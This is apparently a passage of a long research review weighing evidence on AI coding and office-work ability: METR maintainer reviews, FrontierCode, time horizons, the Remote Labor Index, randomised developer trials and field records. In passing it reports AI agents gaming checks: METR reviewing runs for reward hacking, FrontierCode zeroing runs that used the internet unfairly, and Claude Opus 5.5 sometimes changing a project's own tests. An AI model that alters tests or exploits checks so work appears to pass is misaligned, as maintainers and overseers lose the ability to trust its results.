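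where *e* is the error when all *n* points are included, *t* is the release date and *h* is larger for points far from the average date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out eight months before the next model in the study. Its *h* is about 0.84, so leaving it out multiplies the line's error by about six. For a flat line, the multiplier is 1.25 for every model. With only five models and this much sampling error, a flat line would on average do as well as a rising one even if adjusted acceptance were really climbing by about 12 points a year.

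The flat line beat the step, which should have cast doubt on the test. This result means the test also missed the jump from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet, which METR describes as large and the essay's author could see in the chart. The test therefore can't establish that nothing improved afterwards.

Readers also objected that GPT-5 was the only OpenAI model, so its poor result near the end of the series may reflect OpenAI's coding style more than the passage of time. They added that an all-or-nothing decision can hide steady improvement, as it did when Claude Opus 4's failures became less serious, and that the data stop before Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers consider the turning point. Entropic Thoughts had anticipated the last objection and answered, reasonably for March 2026, that people had announced recent leaps throughout 2025 and that nobody had measured the newer models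 as carefully. METR's data don't show that acceptance improved between February and September 2025, but they are far too limited to rule it out.

### Maintainers' criteria and the models of 2026

The closest tests of newer models replace the blind reviewer with criteria that experts write in advance. In June 2026 Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released FrontierCode. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. The developers also listed the faults that would make them refuse a patch. A patch with any of these faults scores zero, and other patches earn points for qualities such as readability. Programs check most of the criteria that can be checked automatically, including whether the agent's own tests fail on the original code, as useful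 tests should. A language model judges style.

In one task, the agent has to write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of each long warning and the old method for the rest. The output is the same today, so an ordinary test would pass. But if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line of each long warning would go to the new place and the rest would still go to the old one. This is grounds for refusal under the maintainer's criteria.

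Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks and 51.8% on all 150. The share of its patches without a disqualifying fault must be at least as high as these scores, since an acceptable patch can still lose points for style. The model scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but on different tasks, so the drop doesn't measure how much passing code maintainers would reject.

Later models have done better. LLM Reference, which copies Cognition's results, lists Claude Opus 5 at 53.4% in July and Claude Opus 5.5 at 54.6% in October on the 100 hardest tasks. Both used version 1.1 of the benchmark, which, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, gives zero to runs that use the internet unfairly. Because the benchmark changed, it is impossible to tell how much of the rise from 34.3% came from better models. Still, a rise this large does not support the idea that scores improve while quality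 does not. Cognition has a commercial interest in the subject, and a language model applying a maintainer's rules may miss things the maintainer would notice.

Vrdoljak and colleagues asked the engineers who wrote ExpertCrowd-SWE to grade patches by whether they would merge them. Some of the engineers' rules cap a patch's score if it lacks something essential, and others give it zero, for example if it changes the project's own tests. Claude Opus 5.5 broke at least one of these rules in about one in seven runs. On one task it scored zero every time, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much weaker model overall, averaged 75.6%.

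Opus 5.5 lost nearly 33 points, but only 3.7 of them for breaking these rules. It lost most of the rest because its code didn't deliver required behaviour. METR's maintainers often rejected code that worked, whereas on these deliberately hard tasks the best models of late 2026 more often left part of the work undone. The comparison provides little evidence about style, because programs do more than 99% of the grading by weight.

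### Acceptance outside a blind review

Reviewers in real projects often know or suspect that a model wrote the code, so project records are not a substitute for paying maintainers to review patches blind, though they may be cheaper. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) lists the reasons maintainers gave for closing such changes. Some are technical, such as code that doesn't build, and others amount to "looks AI to me". In most cases the maintainer left no comment.

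Surveys suggest the same thing. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked developers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed its automated checks. For refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, 146 respondents were less willing if AI had written the change, and 21 were more willing. The reason may be accountability rather than prejudice. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, reviewers of AI-written changes wanted a clear statement of who was responsible for the code, which even a well-written patch doesn't provide. Both surveys record what people say they would do. If they act on it, acceptance rates in real projects will make AI code look worse than a blind review would.

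Maintainers also accept code that doesn't achieve its stated purpose. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes in which coding agents tried to make software faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower at its main job. Nearly half also changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests didn't cover, and in most cases the tests also passed on the old, slow code.

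## Long tasks and paid freelance projects

Most of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, the source of the patches that METR's maintainers judged, would take an experienced engineer less than an hour to fix. A model can do well on bugs like these and still be unable to finish a task that takes a person several days. METR's time horizon is meant to measure how well models perform as tasks get longer. The Remote Labor Index tests more directly whether agents can complete whole projects that clients had paid freelancers to do.

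### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or security, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can. They generally have the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which a single very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task for faults, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

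METR then tests the model on a small separate set of tasks to pick a scaffold, and runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Programs score the results. Human reviewers check runs that may involve reward hacking and change the score if necessary.

The last step is to fit a curve that predicts the chance of success from the length of the task:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

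Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is exactly 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. Setting the chance to 80% gives the other figure that METR reports:

$$t_{80} = h\cdot 2^{-\ln 4/\beta}$$

If β is 0.7, the 80% horizon is about a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model that completes half of eight-hour tasks would then complete 80% of two-hour tasks.

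Both figures come from one curve with only two adjustable numbers, so they aren't independent. METR pointed out in January 2026 that getting better at very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. The extra successes flatten the curve, even though the model hasn't got worse at anything.

The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often take it to be how long an agent can work on its own. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an agent doesn't have an even chance of success on every task at its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

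### From one hour to a working week

METR published its first results in March 2025. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of a little under an hour, and the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 4 hours and 50 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers, uses this figure as an example.

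Claude Opus 4.6 followed two and a half months later with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which runs from just above the previous model's central estimate to more than 13 times that estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally but still thought the result showed faster progress than expected. In January, Cotra had predicted a leading horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40.

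In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That is close to the top of Cotra's range, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

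### Too few long tasks

METR most readily accepts the objection that it has had too few long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* noted that only 14 tasks in the original set fell in the range that mattered most for the models of 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on almost 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours, which suggests a 50% horizon above an hour. Its measured horizon was lower because it failed every task of two to four hours, which pulled the whole curve down. With so few tasks, a developer could also extend its model's horizon considerably by training on similar ones.

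In January 2026, METR expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, it said even the larger set was nearly saturated. None of the tasks took more than 30 hours. METR estimated in March that the choice of tasks alone could often make a time horizon wrong by a factor of two in either direction. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

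With the November tasks, METR no longer has a shortage of tasks long enough to test current models. But according to Faisal, most of the human completion times are estimates, because timing several professionals for a week or more on every task would be very expensive. METR is therefore less certain about task length than it was before.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human completion times affect METR's time horizons. METR's original analysis treats each time as exact and ignores failed human attempts. People who gave up would presumably have needed longer than those who finished, so ignoring them makes tasks look shorter than they are. Accounting for failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. METR,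 however, thinks its times are probably too long, because its contractors lack the background knowledge that someone doing the same work every day would have.

The doubling time is much more dependable, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If METR's human times were all twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon would also be twice as long, but the rate of growth would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would change that rate. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check without more data.

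Even if the doubling time is accurate, progress may not be steady. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) replaced METR's curve with a more flexible one, using 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks, but above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the growth since early 2025 more impressive, because it happened in the range where longer tasks are harder.

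### Tidy tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Most paid work is messier, as METR acknowledges. In its first study, agents did worse on messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on tidy ones. In later work, METR found that performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic checks. The same happened when maintainers reviewed code that had passed its tests.

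Another complaint is that a long task may not need much memory. METR tries to exclude tasks that consist of many short ones, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems would count as one-hour tasks. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. But whoever does the task still starts with no experience of that system. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who has worked on the same software for three years already knows the reasons for its quirks and may need only a few minutes.

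The November update included some tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) adds that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a research idea is good. Yet METR rated Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier models had been clearly below it. Judgement seems to be improving too, but METR has too few of these tasks to say how fast.

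### Horizons inside AI companies

OpenAI and Google have begun to publish figures on how well agents do the tasks their own employees give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the company's researchers. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents finished 46% of the researchers' two-to-four-hour tasks without human help. The agents were good at monitoring the training of new models but failed three-quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished ones.

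METR's results would suggest a much higher success rate. For a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a β of 0.7, the curve predicts about 93% success on three-hour tasks.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares in-house 80% horizons with estimates of what METR would have found for the same models. The in-house horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. The METR estimates, which Naam derived from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, are 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison depends on that conversion because METR didn't test these models directly.

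Critics have suggested to Naam that some of the in-house tasks may have been impossible, which would greatly affect the 80% horizon. If 15% of the tasks employees hand over can't be done, for instance because a file is missing, a model must succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. With β at 0.7, that shrinks its 80% horizon from a quarter of the 50% horizon to about a sixteenth. If 20% were impossible, no model would have an 80% horizon. But 15% would shorten the horizon only fourfold and leave most of the gap between 46% and 93% unexplained.

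Naam also found that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. This is more troubling for anyone who expects METR's gains to carry over, because a fixed share of impossible tasks would shorten the horizon but wouldn't slow its growth. But growth would look slow if researchers gave agents messier work as the agents improved, which would be sensible. A fair comparison would test old and new models on the same in-house tasks.

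### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of converting task lengths into useful work by using projects that someone has already paid for. It contains 240 projects collected from freelancers, each with the client's brief, the files the freelancer received and the finished work. The agent gets the same brief and files, and human graders decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

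The projects include architectural drawings, product designs, animated videos, games, audio and data analysis, and half of them took the freelancer more than 11 hours. Few resemble the bug fixes in SWE-bench. The index is therefore a good test of whether models have improved outside the work coding benchmarks cover, but weaker evidence about software engineering.

In October 2025 the best agent passed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Many of the failures were basic, such as files that wouldn't open or missing parts of the job. Much of the work that agents did finish was too poor to sell.

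A little over a year later, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 99 projects, or 41.3% of the total. Anthropic published this result in a table with *Claude Fable 5.2* in November 2026, and some other scores in the table help to interpret it.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Remote Labor Index | AA-Briefcase, criteria met | AA-Briefcase, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 17.9% | 61.5% | 1669 |
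| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 20.8% | 52.0% | 1569 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 21.3% | 61.2% | 1800 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | 41.3% | 66.1% | 1785 |

Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 on the Remote Labor Index at its "High" effort setting and reports the other models' scores at their highest available settings, so a higher effort setting doesn't explain Fable 5.2's lead. The Claude models ran with Anthropic's usual safeguards on. With 240 projects, a score of 41.3% has a margin of error of about six points, which is much smaller than Fable 5.2's lead. The scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by one project.

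Coding scores were a poor guide to the size of these differences. Opus 5.5 beat Fable 5.1 by 13 points on FrontierCode, the benchmark based on maintainers' criteria, but by only eight projects on the Remote Labor Index, a gap that could be due to chance. Fable 5.2 then beat Opus 5.5 by less than four points on FrontierCode but passed almost twice as many freelance projects. A client relying on METR's horizons would also have been misled. By that measure, GPT-6 Astra can usually finish a week of software work, but it passed only about a fifth of the 11-hour freelance projects. METR expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work.

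The rise from six projects to 99 is very hard to explain if models have only become better at passing automated tests, because an agent can't satisfy a human grader by guessing a function's name or copying a fix from a project's history. The rise also rules out the stronger claim that progress on practical work stopped in 2025.

The score could still reflect narrow ability, because the method is public and a developer can commission the same kinds of freelance projects for training. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 as its best model for 3D worlds, hardware parts, animations and videos with sound, which closely match the projects in the index. If Anthropic trained the model on such work, clients who want an animation still benefit, but the score is weaker evidence of how the model would do on jobs that nobody trained it for.

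More than half of the projects still fail, and a failure costs the client something. Suppose a client lets an agent try first and hires a freelancer only if the result isn't good enough. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, and running it and checking its work costs a share *k* of the freelancer's fee, the average cost as a share of that fee is

$$k + (1-p)$$

This is cheaper than hiring the freelancer straight away only if *p* is greater than *k*. If *k* is 25%, an agent that passes 2.5% of projects and one that passes 21% would both lose the client money, while one that passes 41% would save about 16%. Models could therefore have improved eightfold on this index before the next improvement made them worth using for such a client. Clients who can tell beforehand which projects suit an agent would benefit sooner.

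### Expert judgement of office work

Shorter office tasks have looked easier for AI. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which, and they judged the best model's work at least as good just under half the time. Weeks later, the best agent scored 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests measure whether the AI matched a professional, so the gap comes mostly from the tasks. GDPval's tasks were smaller and came with fuller instructions, and most required a document, a spreadsheet or slides.

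AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, gives each model one score for meeting a list of criteria and a separate rating based on head-to-head comparisons, like Arena's. Fable 5.2 leads on the criteria, but Opus 5.5 has a slightly higher rating. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon met 61.8% of the criteria, marginally more than Opus 5.5, but its rating was only 1611. On the usual scale, this means Opus 5.5's work would win about three out of four comparisons with Gemini's. A list of criteria evidently misses much of what makes one piece of work better than another.

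Epoch AI used a stricter test, taking tasks from its own work and asking whether models could meet the standard it expects of employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, and none met that standard. Epoch is a single employer judging its own kind of research, and because every model failed, the result doesn't show how much closer the newest ones came. But Epoch knows what work it would accept from a colleague and, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, has no model to sell.

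## Randomised trials of developers using AI tools

In METR's time-horizon tests and the Remote Labor Index, agents work alone. Most developers work alongside an agent, so the time they save also depends on how long they spend instructing it and fixing its code. Randomised trials measure the combined effect.

METR ran the best-known of these trials between February and June 2025 and reported that AI tools had made experienced developers slower (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). METR started a second experiment that August, but by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

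### METR's early-2025 trial

METR paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task, with equal probability, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported their own working times.

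METR fixed the list of tasks in advance. If it had counted finished pull requests instead, developers who split their work into smaller pieces when using AI would have looked more productive.

METR measured the effect as the percentage change in completion time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

A positive *S* means that tasks took longer with AI. METR's estimate was +19%, with a 95% interval from +2% to +39%. The slowdown could therefore have been tiny or severe, but a large speedup is very unlikely. The unadjusted averages differed by 34%, but the tasks that allowed AI happened to be somewhat harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and METR's estimate corrects for this.

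The developers had expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%. After the trial, they still believed it had shortened them by 20%. Outside experts made less accurate predictions. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine learning specialists predicted 38%.

The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest, but they misjudged how AI would affect those times. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it felt faster. Screen recordings show that when they could use AI, they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, checking output, waiting and doing nothing visible.

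Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found a similar pattern across research on coding assistants. Reported effects are often positive, but more so in studies that rely on developers' perceptions than in those that use objective measurements.

This matters because surveys are much easier to run than trials. In May 2026, METR surveyed people who use AI, asking separately about its effects on their speed and on the value of their work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, puts the average self-reported gain at about twofold. Developers in the trial thought tasks took 80% as long with AI as without it, but the tasks actually took 119% as long, so the developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the survey participants made the same error, a twofold gain would really be about 1.3-fold. Their error could easily be smaller, though, since Kwa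 attributes part of the trial developers' error to inexperience with AI.

### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear answer on the other ten. They warn that the trial was too small to test any one of them properly.

One likely cause of the slowdown is that the developers knew their projects well. AI slowed them more on tasks they had more experience with and less on tasks where they needed to look things up. One developer using an unfamiliar Git feature thought the job would have taken three more hours without AI. Another said no agent could do better than the maintainer of a very specialised part of the code.

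The projects' size and history also seem to have made the work harder for the AI. It sometimes edited unrelated parts of a file, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about the code, such as which odd-looking line had to stay because older data depended on it. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Three-quarters of them said they read every line it wrote, and more than half said they often had to make major changes. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded the result and did the work by hand.

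Reviewing AI output and waiting for it explain only part of the slowdown. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, so about 16% of the time spent on them was extra. In the recordings METR analysed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, or about 13% in total. They also saved some time writing code, so the rest of the extra time must have gone to other activities, such as writing prompts and following approaches that failed.

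The developers were allowed to work without AI, so none of this would have slowed them down if they had used it only where it helped. Becker and colleagues therefore also list over-optimism about AI as a cause of the slowdown.

It is less clear from the trial whether better use of the tools would have removed the slowdown. Developers who already knew Cursor were slowed about as much as the others, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. But Cursor used few tokens compared with setups designed to get the most out of a model, and several developers said that being in an experiment had tempted them to overuse AI. Part of the slowdown could therefore have come from a failure to use abilities the models already had.

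Some simpler explanations for the slowdown look unlikely. The developers mostly used the best models of the time. Those who worked in a similar editor with and without AI were still 24% slower with AI, so an unfamiliar editor wasn't the cause. METR found only three cases of forbidden AI use in 54 recordings.

The result therefore applies to experts working on large, mature projects with the models of early 2025. Becker and colleagues say it doesn't show that AI slows down most developers, or that later models wouldn't help the developers in the study.

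### The second experiment and its minus signs

For the second experiment, METR brought back 10 of the original developers and recruited 47 new ones, some from smaller and younger projects. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks with newer tools, as agents such as Claude Code and Codex were becoming common. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

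For the returning developers, *S* was −18%, with an interval from −38% to +9%. For the new ones it was −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%. A negative number means that tasks took less time with AI. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI, the estimates imply these times with it:

| Group | Time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 119 minutes | 102 to 139 |
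| Returning developers, late 2025 | 82 minutes | 62 to 109 |
| New developers, late 2025 | 96 minutes | 85 to 109 |

The signs have caused confusion, partly because METR calls the newer result a "speedup of -18%", which sounds like a slowdown but means that tasks took 18% less time. Domenic, who took part in the first trial, used the opposite convention and wrote that trial's interval as −40% to −2%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, says the estimate for the original group was "essentially unchanged" in the update. The reviewers probably overlooked the minus sign, since the estimate changed from 19% more time to 18% less.

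A percentage cut in time per task allows a larger percentage increase in output. A developer who needs 18% less time for each task can do about 22% more tasks in the same hours, because 100/82 is about 1.22.

Both of the newer intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, objects to posts that presented the update as proof of an 18% productivity gain, because METR considered the data too compromised to be reliable. METR does think AI probably helped developers more in early 2026 than a year before, largely because of conversations with participants, but it calls its own data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

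### How selection can hide a gain

METR's main concern was that the experiment missed the people and tasks that benefited most from AI. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks by hand. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity* misreports the 30% to 50% figure as the share of invited developers who refused to join.

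Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 120 minutes without AI. With AI, seven would take 115 minutes each and three would take 30, cutting the total from 1,200 minutes to 895, a saving of 25%. If the developer submits only the seven that take 115 minutes, the experiment will measure a saving of 4%. That figure is correct for the submitted tasks, but adding more tasks chosen in the same way would not bring it closer to 25%.

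The bias across the whole experiment would be smaller, because most developers didn't report withholding tasks. If 40% of the developers were like the one in this example and the rest really saved 4%, the average saving would be about 13%. This estimate still leaves out developers who refused to join.

However, METR assumes that the withheld tasks would have shown large gains because developers expected them to, and its first trial showed how wrong such expectations can be. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) used the published data to check whether developers' expectations were more accurate this time. AI shortened tasks by about 12% when developers had predicted a substantial saving, compared with 6% overall. The expectations therefore had some predictive value, and the withheld tasks probably would have shown a gain. But if those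 tasks were similar to the submitted tasks with substantial predicted savings, the gain would have been modest.

METR's pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made selection worse, because developers had less reason to accept working without AI. METR thinks rising expectations of AI mattered more, but it changed the pay and the tools at the same time and can't separate their effects.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of them. If developers mainly abandon long tasks, the tasks they finish without AI are unusually short, which makes AI look less helpful than it is.

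Agents also make working time harder to define. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent, works on something else for 40 minutes while it runs, then spends 10 minutes checking the result. The task takes an hour from start to finish but only 20 minutes of the developer's attention. If it would have taken an hour without AI, the measured saving is either zero or two-thirds, depending on which figure the developer reports.

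For these reasons, METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds on the real benefit. It plans to try shorter experiments with higher pay, experiments that give everyone the same task, and experiments that assign each developer to work either always with AI or always without it. The last design would stop developers from withholding individual tasks but would probably drive away even more of those who rely on AI.

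### Other randomised trials

Most earlier trials found that AI helped, but they measured different things. Peng and colleagues asked developers to build a very basic web server and showed them the tests it had to pass. At Google, Paradis and colleagues gave 96 engineers a more complicated C++ task. Weber and colleagues also set artificial tasks, but measured how many requirements developers met. Cui and colleagues studied ordinary work at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Gambacorta and colleagues counted the lines of code that programmers wrote.

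| Trial | Developers and work | Tools and date | Effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | A basic web server | GitHub Copilot, published 2023 | 56% less time |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers, one assigned task | Google's internal tools, published 2024 | 21% less time |
| Weber and colleagues | Assigned programming tasks | Models weaker than GPT-4 | 65% more requirements met |
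| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 developers at three companies, ordinary work | GitHub Copilot, with models weaker than GPT-4 | 26% more tasks completed |
| Gambacorta and colleagues | Ordinary work | Models weaker than GPT-4 | 55% more output |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 experts, their own projects | Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, early 2025 | 19% more time |
| METR, returning developers | 10 experts, their own projects | Newest tools, from August 2025 | 18% less time |
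| METR, new developers | 47 experienced developers, their own projects | Newest tools, from August 2025 | 4% less time |

The effects for the first five trials come from Becker and colleagues' comparison of the literature. The size of Cui's trial comes from *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), and the number of Google engineers comes from *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity*.

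The trials with weaker models reported larger gains than METR's, so model strength can't be the main reason for the difference. The type of work is a more likely reason. A basic web server requires no knowledge of an existing project, and the models' training data probably included many similar programs. The developers' experience also matters. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), the gain in Cui's trial was concentrated among junior developers, while senior developers who knew their code saw little or no measurable improvement. All the developers in METR's first trial were senior and knew their code.

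Measures of output can also rise without anyone getting more done. Kwa looked at the ten developers in METR's first trial who had worked both with and without AI. Their finished changes contained between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code when they could use AI. If METR had counted lines instead of hours, it might have reported a large productivity gain instead of a slowdown. Some of the extra code, such as more thorough tests, may have been useful, but a line count can't show how much.

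Pull requests are a better measure than lines of code, but estimates based on them vary too. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* cites an analysis in which Copilot increased weekly pull requests by 12.9% to 21.8% at Microsoft and by 7.5% to 8.7% at Accenture. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that some field experiments found significantly more merged pull requests and others found no significant change. Wittig and colleagues counted 187 measures of productivity and related outcomes in the literature, but a typical study used only five, so readers often cannot tell whether two studies disagree or just measured different things.

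A faster developer could also leave behind code that slows down the next one. A preregistered experiment tested for this with 151 participants, nearly all of them professionals. Some participants added a feature to a Java web application with or without AI, then new participants developed the resulting code further without AI. The second group's results did not differ significantly between code written with AI and code written without it. That is mildly reassuring, but the experiment tested only a single feature, and real projects accumulate thousands of changes over many years.

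### Comparing one model with the next

Nearly all of these trials compare work done with AI to work done without it, rather than a model with its successor. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (late 2026) still compared robot programmers' work with and without an agent. In that trial, the team lead who graded the code knew which solutions had involved AI.

METR's two experiments allow a closer comparison because ten developers took part in both. Tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it in the first experiment and 18% less time in the second, so the ratio of time with AI to time without it fell by about 31% (0.82/1.19 ≈ 0.69). If the two estimates are treated as independent, the interval for this fall is about 5% to 50%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of better models. In the second experiment, the developers also had better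 agents and more practice, were paid less, and chose different tasks. The first estimate also includes six people who didn't return.

Hua describes two other approaches. In one experiment, people did assigned tasks with models of different sizes, which keeps the work constant but doesn't show what happens in their real jobs. Another study compared Python and R projects before and after Copilot received a new model in June 2022, but it followed projects instead of individual developers.

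The obvious solution is to give every developer AI and randomise which model they get. A trial like this would need to be large, because the difference between two good models is probably smaller than the difference between AI and nothing. METR's interval for the 47 new developers implies a standard error of about 0.063 on the logarithm of the time ratio. A comparison of two models with the same precision would have an 80% chance of detecting a time saving of

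$$1-e^{-2.8\times 0.063} \approx 16\%$$

A trial the size of METR's would usually miss a 5% time saving from a new model, equivalent to two hours in a 40-hour week. To detect a saving that small reliably, METR would need about twelve times as many tasks, or roughly 10,000.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published at the end of November, describes a pilot of this approach. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, and eight hours of active working time to reduce the running time of a script that fine-tunes a model (trains it further). People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

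This design avoids most of the problems that spoiled METR's second experiment. Nobody has to work without AI, nobody can withhold a task, and counting only active time makes it clearer how much time a person saves while an agent runs. People also reached the same measured result in less time, which is hard to explain if newer models have only inflated scores.

The speed-up doesn't mean that the final scripts ran 1.8 times as fast. If most of the possible improvement comes early, even a large head start may make little difference after eight hours. The task was also much like a benchmark, with a clear goal and a result that a program can measure, so the narrow-ability reading also predicts a gain on it. METR's 2025 trial involved old code full of unwritten rules, and maintainers who had to approve the changes. The pilot doesn't show whether Fable 5's advantage would be as large on work like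 that.

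## Records from software teams at work

Software teams leave detailed records of their ordinary work. GitHub keeps every commit (a saved set of changes with a short description), every pull request with its reviewers' comments, and every release (a version of the program packaged for users). Other systems log finished tasks and faults in running software. Researchers can use these records to study teams that already use AI without asking anyone to give it up. METR's second experiment did ask this, which drove developers away, and in February 2026 METR said it would also study such records. By then, Claude Code was writing about 4% of GitHub commits.

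The drawback of these records is that nobody assigned the AI tools at random. Teams that adopt AI early may already be busier or better funded than the rest, so a reader who simply compares the two groups could credit AI with a difference that was there before.

### Separating a tool's effect from other changes

The usual remedy is a difference-in-differences study. Researchers measure how much the adopters changed, then subtract how much similar non-adopters changed over the same period:

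$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (N_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{before}})$$

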